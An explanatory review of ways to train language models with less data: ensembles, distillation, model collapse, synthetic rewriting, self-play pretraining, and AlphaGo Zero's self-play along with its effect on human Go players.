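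Running many models for every prediction takes a lot of computation, but distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, avoids most of it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single fresh model, one-eighth the size of the ensemble, on a mixture of that text and the original data. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the distilled model 3.36, and an ordinary model of the same size as the distilled one 3.57, so distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. A fresh model also outperformed its teacher when the teacher was a single model of the same size, which is surprising because models trained on machine-written text often get worse.

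The researchers report a 17.5-fold saving in data, but some of that saving comes from better tuning. They gave an existing model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, but it used older training settings. Changing just one setting, the number of examples per training step, had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better tuning might have helped the larger run as well.

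### Slowrun and q0

In February 2026 the research lab Q Labs (2026) turned the problem into an open contest called Slowrun. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. One track has almost no limit on time or hardware. Its first entry, a single model trained for 47 minutes on eight graphics chips, had a loss of 3.402. An ensemble of eight such models reached 3.264 the next day. By April 23 a larger ensemble, trained for 68 hours on 32 chips, had lowered the record to 3.001. This ensemble gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 5.0%, up from 3.3% for the first entry, and took about 350 times as much computing to train.

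Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as reshuffling the text before every pass or running some layers several times. Entrants keep the changes that lower the loss on one held-out sample, so a little of the progress may be specific to that sample.

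Members of the lab and a Princeton researcher later combined the best ideas in a method called *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which avoids training every member of the ensemble from scratch. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two epochs and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high learning rate moves the model away from its current solution and the low one lets it settle into another, so the copies differ enough to be worth averaging.

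Each new copy also learns from the one before. Ordinary training shows the model only the word that came next, while the previous copy supplies a probability for every possible word. If the text has "the cat sat on the mat", the earlier copy might also give some probability to "rug" and almost none to "senate", from which the new copy learns something about how words relate. In the last step, the researchers use a small extra set of text, which is new input, to decide how much weight each copy should have.

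After a total of 256 epochs, q0 had a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independently trained models with the same number of epochs. Extending q0's training to 960 epochs reduced the loss only to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues estimated that this longest run was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard model. That figure is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because their baseline already repeated the text as often as was useful. On three question-answering tests, q0 scored 66.0% on average, compared with 64.4% for the independent models. The standard error on each test was about one percentage point, so the benefit for actual tasks is much less certain than the fall in loss.

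All these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on about 160,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues' main dataset contains, and 320,000 times as much as Slowrun's. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at all four dataset sizes they tried, which is encouraging, but the largest was only 1.6 billion tokens. Q Labs says it is an open question whether the winning techniques work at larger scale.

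### Was the other kind of model really better?

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model has a different task each time it sees the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) and related work found that diffusion models gained more from repeated text than autoregressive models did, which made it seem that the autoregressive design was wasting data.

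Later comparisons suggest that diffusion models' advantage comes largely from regularization. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and found that autoregressive models could do as well with enough regularization. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested both designs on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, diffusion had the lower loss, 3.60 compared with 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the autoregressive model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two were about equal.

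Randomly hiding tokens in the training text still helped a little. When the same researchers did this with well-regularized autoregressive models, the models improved about as much as they would have with 1.3 times as much data. That is a more believable estimate of what the technique adds than the original gap of 0.28, most of which disappeared once the weaker model was properly tuned.

### Machines and children

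Two hundred million tokens is also about as much language as a person takes in while growing up. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, gets this figure in his June 2026 post *The data black hole at the center of AI* by assuming that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's 32 trillion is 160,000 times the human figure. If q0's 12.9-fold saving held at that scale, which nobody has shown, the model would still need about 12,000 times as much language as a person. A child also hears most sentences only once, whereas q0's longest run processes 96 billion tokens, counting repeats.

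The ratio overstates the gap in data efficiency, however, because a frontier model can answer questions about far more subjects than any person, and it used some of those trillions of tokens to learn them. BabyLM, a research contest, makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 12. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites BabyLM among several like-for-like comparisons in which neural networks learn from small datasets about as well as people or animals do. But BabyLM's tests mostly cover grammar and basic understanding, which are a small part of what a 12-year-old can do with language.

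The choice of measure can change whether people or language models come out ahead. Gwern notes that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicted the next word better than people can, as measured by loss, but did far worse than they do on most tasks that use language.

A common objection to Dwarkesh Patel's comparison is that much of a child's learning already happened through evolution. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could more plausibly supply a good way of learning, including built-in drives such as curiosity. Patel adds that even a fully trained model needs examples from hundreds of experts to acquire a new professional skill, while an educated person doesn't. This second argument is only partly convincing, because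 current models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on what people learn before they start a task. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game to make ladders, monsters and keys unrecognizable. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours draws on about 16 years of experience with moving objects. In a reply, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that point but says no known program could spend those years on videos, games and books and then learn to drive in a few dozen hours. The person therefore still learns to drive with less practice, even when the total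 amounts of data are more equal.

Another objection is that children take in sights, sounds and touch as well as speech. Patel estimates that all this input would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would close much of the gap. Yet most of it is repetitive, so its raw quantity is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. People who are blind from birth miss what is probably the great majority of sensory data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in much less language than Patel's 200 million tokens. Sensory experience surely helps people learn what words refer to, but its volume can't be the main reason they need so little text.

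Brain size is harder to dismiss. The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 trillion parameters in the largest models, and larger models generally need less data. But Patel calculates from the scaling law that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. When a developer divides computing well between model size and data, the limits on each add similar amounts to the loss. An infinite model would remove the part due to size, so the data could shrink until the part due to data had roughly doubled, leaving the loss unchanged. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the model would need about 8.5 times less text.

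That formula comes from models trained on their text only once, and Xu, Wu and colleagues found that it fits poorly when models train repeatedly on a small dataset. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones, so extra size helped less when text was scarce. Patel therefore seems right that size alone won't close the gap. But the formula doesn't cover changes in how models learn. In small experiments, better regularization and ensembles have already reduced the text needed by more than infinite size would under the formula.

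## When does training on a model's own output help, and when does it do harm?

When repeating a text in training no longer helps, a developer can have a model write more text and train on that. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model or program rather than collected from the world. It can make existing information easier to learn, but it can also degrade a model over successive rounds of training, most reliably when the model's output replaces the original data.

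### Model collapse in its simplest form

Suppose someone takes 100 measurements from a normal distribution, the bell curve. Two numbers describe the curve completely: its mean and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They calculate both from the sample, throw the measurements away, draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, and repeat. A sample's values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the calculated variance is on average 1% too small. After 100 rounds, the expected variance as a fraction of the original is

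$$\left(\frac{99}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A few lucky runs pull that average up, and the median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. The fitted mean also drifts, because each round adds sampling error to the errors before it. It is typically off by 0.1 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) after the first fit, and by about 0.8 after the hundredth.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias, but the collapse still happens. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so multiplying by many such factors tends to shrink the variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 under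 this corrected formula.

When a model is trained on its own output, rare cases disappear first. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has narrowed so much that it hardly resembles the original data.

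They also tested a language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. Training it further on Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, the next generation trained on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the later generations saw none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The test was harsh because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so reduces variety even before any training.

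### Does keeping the real data prevent collapse?

The outcome changes if the person with the 100 measurements keeps them, adds each new batch to the pool, and fits the curve to everything so far. In round $k$ the new batch is only $1/k$ of the pool, so its sampling error moves the mean by only $1/k$ as much and adds $1/k^2$ as much to the variance of the estimate. With $\sigma^2$ for the true variance and $n$ for the batch size, the total approaches

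$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The typical error in the mean therefore rises from 0.10 of a standard deviation to 0.13 and stops there, however many rounds follow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) established a similar limit for linear regression, and *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the result to a wider family of statistical models. Keeping the old data limits the damage, but the estimate is still worse than the one from the first 100 measurements alone.

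To get closer to the truth, the learner needs new measurements. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out how many are enough when each batch mixes real and synthetic values and the learner can't tell them apart. Let $\alpha_t$ be the synthetic share of batch $t$, $n_t$ the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

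$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the pool that is newly arrived real data. If all batches are the same size, 1% real data in every batch is enough, because the terms then shrink like $1/t$ and their sum grows without limit. Even a real share that falls like $1/\log t$ is enough, but one that falls like $1/t$ is not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the typical error takes about four times as much data, as it does for the coin. If 90% is synthetic, it takes about a thousand times as much under the recursion that Turgeman and Tirer analyse. A learner who could pick out the real 10% and discard the rest would again need only about four times as much. In this setting, a reliable way to recognise machine-written text would help far more than extra text.

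Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is too much. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

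Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the term whenever a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the person who keeps all the batches suffers collapse, because after 100 rounds their 10,000 values give an error of 0.13, while 10,000 real measurements would have given 0.01. They have avoided collapse if the term means that the error grows without limit.

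The outcome also depends on what is assumed about the source of the synthetic data. Suppose 0.1% of the values always come from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. The overall mean will then be off by 0.001 of a standard deviation, however much data is added in the same proportions, and beyond about a million values this error exceeds the random error. Turgeman and Tirer instead refit their generator in every round, so its errors shrink as the pool improves. Neither case exactly matches the situation of language model developers, who also filter the data they collect and choose what to generate.

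### Rewriting a fixed corpus

Synthetic text does the most harm when it is used in place of new observations. A developer can instead keep the original text and use a model to restate its contents in other ways. One page might give the year a bridge opened, and another the year its engineer was born. Together they imply the engineer's age at the opening, but training on each page separately doesn't require a model to calculate it. A synthetic page that states the age adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the existing information easier to use.

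Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried three ways of rewriting 200 million tokens of web text. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write the new text, and trained 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of the original and new text. The first method was to rephrase each of 164,000 documents 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia article. The second was to join all the rephrasings of a document into one long text, with the original at the end. The third was to split each document at 32 points and have Llama write the reasoning that leads from the text before each point to the text after it.

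| Added material | Equivalent increase in real text | Gain in average accuracy on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rephrasings | 1.48-fold | 5% |
| Joined rephrasings | 1.64-fold | 6% |
| Written-out reasoning | 1.80-fold | 9% |

Rephrasing lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, even though encyclopedia articles are a different kind of text. The longer documents helped further, mainly because the models could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the original usually contains more detail than the rephrasings, so predicting it from them is harder and teaches the model more. The chess experiment of Finzi and colleagues, in which models learned more when they worked out the moves from the final position, fits this explanation.

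These gains don't show how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens, because Llama had learned from far more text and could pass some of that on. Kim and colleagues found that a student model five times larger gained even more, and they take this as evidence against the idea that rewriting helps only weak students. But that student, at about 1.5 billion parameters, was still much smaller than Llama. The same problem affects Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM*, a system in which existing language models write questions and answers based on web pages. Its gains largely levelled off after about 300 billion synthetic tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) excludes stronger teachers from its tests because any model can improve by copying a better one.

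Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rephrase documents for its own further training, without a stronger model as teacher. On QuALITY, a test of questions about particular long articles and stories, training repeatedly on the original texts raised the score by at most 3.5 points. Training on the rephrasings for the same number of tokens raised it by 16.6 points, and the score was still rising after hundreds of versions of each document. Letting the model look up passages while answering raised it by 21.9 points, so training on the rephrasings achieved about three quarters of the gain from lookup.

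The method did much less for anatomy. Training on rephrased textbooks raised the score on an anatomy exam by at most 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the originals, while letting the model look up passages raised it by 12.6. Kotha and colleagues suggest that this is because people wrote the QuALITY questions about the documents used in training, whereas the anatomy questions probably weren't based on the textbooks. Rephrasing a sentence makes it easier to remember, but an exam question may require a connection that no rephrasing contains.

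If a model can improve itself this way, the improved model might write better material for the next round. Kotha and colleagues tested this by giving the same 8-billion-parameter student rephrasings from generators of different sizes. Increasing the generator from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters added 3.8 points, but increasing it to 70 billion added only 1.2 more. Training the generator on the documents beforehand made no clear difference. Rephrasing is simple enough that a moderately good model already does it about as well as needed, so there is little reason to expect the gains to compound.

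Connecting documents is harder for the generator. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of web pages. They then found pairs of related pages, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it, and trained the model to write one page when given the other. Finally, they had the model write new pages based on the whole collection and trained a fresh model on the old and new pages together.

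The smaller experiment used 10 billion distinct tokens of real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeats with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 points, while training on 200 billion distinct real tokens raised it by 5.5. Synthetic text therefore provided 42% of the benefit of having twenty times as much real text. In a larger experiment with 50 billion distinct real tokens, synthetic text provided 48% of the benefit of having 482 billion distinct real tokens, though both gains were small, at 0.8 and 1.7 points.

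An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic pages from the smaller experiment and 8.7% of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real pages. The synthetic text helped anyway, probably because much of what a model learns from a page is how the ideas in a subject relate to each other. These errors would matter more in a model meant to give correct drug doses. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, but strong regularization makes repeated text considerably more useful, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed some of the gap.

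### Does a training loop need an outside signal?

In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) claim that synthetic data improves a model only when the training loop is open, meaning that an outside signal helps determine what the model learns. The signal could come from a proof checker, a program's test results or a judge that stays the same from round to round. They call a loop closed if everything in it after the original data comes from the model itself and from random numbers.

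The argument starts from the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be what the model ought to learn, $D$ the original data, $S$ the outside signal and $Y$ the trained model. Then

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D)$$

The last term is the information the signal provides about $W$ beyond what the data already contain. Li and colleagues define an open loop as one where this term is positive. In a closed loop it is zero, and if each model trains only on the previous model's output, the models' information about $W$ cannot increase from one to the next.

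One model got worse at judging whether answers met users' requirements as it trained on its own earlier verdicts. It had to infer the requirements for itself. With each round of training it accepted fewer answers, until it rejected almost all of them, though the answers had not changed. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable when read alone.

The experiments on rewriting show that "only" is too strong. Nobody checked Llama's rephrasings or the pages that Yang and colleagues' model wrote, yet the models trained on them improved. This is consistent with the inequality, because a model can learn far less from its data than the data contain, as Llama did when it trained on the original QuALITY texts. The proof that closed loops decline doesn't cover these methods, because it assumes that each model sees only the previous model's output, and both methods kept going back to the original documents.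 The inequality supports the narrower claim that, without an outside signal, a model can't gain more information than its original data contain.

The broader claim could still hold if the documents themselves counted as the outside signal, since they contain things the model has not yet learned. Li and colleagues also give a single-round version of the inequality, with the current model in place of $D$, that would allow this reading. But the criterion would then rule out little except loops that discard their data.

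The formal definition of a closed loop also has trouble with proof checkers, which Li and colleagues count among the best outside signals. If the training data include the axioms and rules of a mathematical system, the data already determine whether any given proof is valid. The checker's verdict then adds no Shannon information, so the loop counts as closed. In practice the verdict is valuable because the model could not reliably have worked it out. To cover this case, a criterion would have to measure usable information rather than Shannon information.

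The criterion is more useful as practical advice about judges, where avoiding systematic errors can matter more than avoiding random ones. Li and colleagues had one judge score each of 1,000 answers 16 times against a list of requirements, and it gave identical verdicts every time for only 24% of the answers. Training with this judge still worked well, because random mistakes, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out over many examples. In another project, the judge was trained on correct solutions that all came from a model that wrote at length and incorrect ones that all came from a model that wrote briefly. Although that loop was open, the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness until the researchers rebalanced the examples.

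### Learning to predict text without reading any

A language model can improve its predictions of human writing by training on the output of computer programs unrelated to that writing. Peter Bloem showed in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) that training on the results of random computations can prepare a model for real data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues trained a second model to choose the programs.

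Both models start with random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language with commands for moving along a tape of bytes, changing a byte, repeating a step, and reading or writing. Such a language can in principle express any computation. In this setup, every string of commands runs and produces output of limited length. In each round, a computer runs a pool of new programs, slightly altered versions of earlier successes, and programs repeated from earlier rounds. The learner trains to predict each byte of their output from the bytes before it. The generator then receives a reward for each program and adjusts its parameters to write more programs like the high-scoring ones.

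Everything depends on the reward. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would fail, because the generator could simply add random bytes, which nobody can learn to predict. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would continue the learner's recent progress:

$$r = \left|\, \langle g,\; P \odot \Delta \rangle \,\right|$$

Here $g$ is the gradient computed from this output, which gives the direction and size of the change to the learner's parameters. $\Delta$ is the difference between the learner's current parameters and its parameters halfway through its training so far. $P$ rescales each parameter's contribution as the training procedure does, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two changes line up. If the learner already predicts a sequence well, $g$ is close to zero. If the sequence is noise, $g$ points in a direction unrelated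 to past progress. Both kinds of sequence earn little reward, and the highest rewards go to sequences just beyond what the learner can do. The researchers chose this formula after trying several others in small experiments.

The generator had produced programs that print geometric sequences by round 256 and Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to find either. To check that the generator kept improving, the researchers trained small models from scratch on collections of its programs from different periods. Collections that included later programs had higher epiplexity, and the models trained on them made better predictions on real text, audio and images.

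The main test was whether a learner that had never trained on real data could predict it. On web text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA, the loss fell steadily as computing for self-play increased. For text, ten times as much computing brought the loss about 25% closer to the level at which it would stop falling, whereas published studies of models trained directly on text imply 10% to 20%. But the loss from self-play levels off at a much higher value, so self-play is not a better way to learn language. Training on randomly chosen programs improved predictions far more slowly than self-play did. Training on text from artificial grammars, which have nested phrases like those of human languages, produced better predictions of text and code than self-play did, but worse predictions of images, music and speech.

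Programs unrelated to English can help a model predict English because they teach it to notice repetition, copy earlier material and continue a pattern, and it can apply those skills to whatever it is given. During the test, the model sees up to 4,096 bytes of context, and those bytes are observations. In one experiment, the researchers showed the learner pairs of numbers with their sums without telling it the task. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half right too. It also learned to reverse strings almost perfectly from examples.

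Cowsik and colleagues account for this by dividing the data term of the scaling law in two:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D_c^{b}} + \frac{C}{D_u^{c}}$$

$D_c$ is the amount of contingent information, such as names, dates and the spelling of words, and $D_u$ is the amount of structure common to many kinds of data. Self-play can increase only $D_u$, so $D_c$ stays the same and keeps the loss high. The researchers conclude that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world". They stress the same limit in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), a news report based on a statement from Tel Aviv University.

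The experiment did use some real data. No model trained on web text or DNA, but the researchers used the loss on both to choose settings such as the learning rate. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would help a large model.

Self-play could still reduce the amount of real data a model needs later. A self-play model given ordinary training on recorded sounds stopped improving after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. These figures also exclude the self-play itself, which ran for up to 34 billion tokens. That much extra computing is hard to justify where real data are plentiful, but it might suit a developer with little data and plenty of computing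 power, especially since one self-play model can serve as the starting point for many others.

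## How did game-playing programs pass the human record without new data?

The rules of Go define the game completely, so a program that has them could work out perfect play without any observations, but this would take far more computing power than anyone has. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, counts about 94 quadrillion ways to play just the first seven moves. People instead relied on experience built up over many centuries. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used some of that experience by first learning to predict human experts' moves. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random parameters, and trained only on games against itself.

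### Proposals, search and results

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player to move. At first, neither output is useful.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of future moves. One trial, called a simulation, starts from the current position and picks a move at every step until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average value of every move that led there. At each step, the simulation picks the move $a$ with the highest score:

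$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N(a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The sum counts the simulations that tried any move from the same position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

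Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, and $c$ is 1. The network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, but B is the better move. Every position after A evaluates to 0, an even game, and every position after B evaluates to 0.3. After ten simulations, each move has had five. A's score is $0 + 0.8 \times 3.16/6$, or 0.42, and B's is $0.3 + 0.2 \times 3.16/6$, or 0.41, so A gets the next simulation. With more simulations, B's higher average comes to outweigh the network's preference for A.

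| Simulations | Spent on A | Spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 24 | 76 |
| 1,600 | 104 | 1,496 |

AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training. For the first 30 moves of a game it chose among moves in proportion to their simulations, which kept the games varied, and after that it played the move with the most. At the end, the program scored the game by the rules and labelled every position with the result $z$, which was 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

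$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log P(a)$$

together with a small penalty on large parameters. Here $v$ is the value the network predicted and $\pi(a)$ is the share of simulations that tried move $a$. In the example, training would push the network's probability for B from 20% towards 93.5%. The next search would then start from better proposals, so it could spend its simulations on more promising lines.

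In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

A larger network then trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the larger network reached 5,185. No human Go player has passed 3,900, according to Beheim. Taken literally, these ratings mean the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against the network.

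When the same program skipped the search and always played its network's most probable move, its rating was only 3,055. So even after 40 days of training, much of its strength still depended on searching in each position.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go under the name AlphaZero. After four hours of training, AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish. It then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The training was this short only because 5,000 specialised chips were producing the practice games, a task that would have taken one chip more than two years.

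### Why the training did not collapse

AlphaGo Zero's network trained on moves found by a search, which were usually stronger than the moves the network had proposed. A model that trains on its own output without such improvement can lose variety and accuracy. Both the search and the scoring relied on the rules of Go, which are an exact simulator because they determine what position follows any move. A program can also plan with rules it has learned, but those may be wrong.

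The rules also determine the result of each game exactly, so the result can be used to check the network's estimates. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program will keep losing from it, and training will lower the estimate. A model trained on its own verdicts lacked this kind of outside check and ended up rejecting almost every answer. Language models can get a similar check on mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify.

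The result of a game shows exactly who won, but it is a much less reliable guide to whether a particular move was good, because a bad move can win if the opponent misses the right reply. Self-play reduces this problem over time, because the opponent improves along with the learner and misses less. It also keeps the results informative by matching the learner with an equal opponent. A game between equal players provides one bit of information, whereas a learner that loses 99% of its games gets only 0.08 bits from each result, on average.

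Self-play increases the usable information about Go without adding any Shannon information. After training, the network can propose in one step a move that previously took 1,600 simulations to find.

### What more computing buys

The clearest measurements of how playing strength grows with computing come from Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program plays these boards perfectly, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

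On every board, the best models played little better than random until training used a minimum amount of computing. Their strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, until it levelled off at perfect play. A player with a 500-point lead wins about 95% of games. If the first 500-point gain required going from one hour of computing to ten, the next would require a hundred hours and the one after that a thousand. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar patterns for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

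A player with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of its Hex games. Jones points out that the same is true of a very simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Training may therefore resemble searching a pool of strategies, where the best one found so far gets harder and harder to beat. Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence, and it would need testing in other games.

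A program can also use computing power to search for moves during play instead of for training. On the 9×9 board, a model with ten times as much training reached the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. The extra training is worthwhile for a program that will play many games, because it is done only once.

The computing needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Training a near-perfect 9×9 player took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much computing as a 9×9 board. Self-play can reach perfect play on a small board, but on a large one the available computing may run out long before then.

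### How much had human players missed?

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. That was too harsh, because AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play. In chess, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the program's network, although it trained on no human games.

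Beheim's study of 118,348 human games of Go, played between 1600 and 2024, also suggests that people had already found much of what matters in the opening. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, when strong programs had become widely available, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Programs trained by self-play tended to play openings much like those people had settled on over centuries.

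Professional Go players had been missing better moves early in the game. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made from 1950 to 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016.

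The gain was about 0.6 percentage points for an ordinary move and 1.1 for a novel one. A novel move is the first in a game to depart from every earlier game on record. These figures are averages per move, and each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Novel moves were on average 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016 and 0.1 points worse afterwards, which suggests that professionals had become much better at telling which unfamiliar moves were worth playing.

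Memorising the programs' moves probably explains part of the players' improvement, especially in the opening, but three results from Shin and colleagues are hard to explain by memorisation alone. When they left out the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. And players replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice.

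Using KataGo as the judge is another complication, because players who adopt a program's style will score better when that program judges them. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that playing more like it should usually mean playing better. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement, mostly early in the game, across 749,190 professional moves.

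Players who couldn't use the programs provide better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes Go players who were serving in the South Korean army when a strong program became freely available. Those without access to it did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

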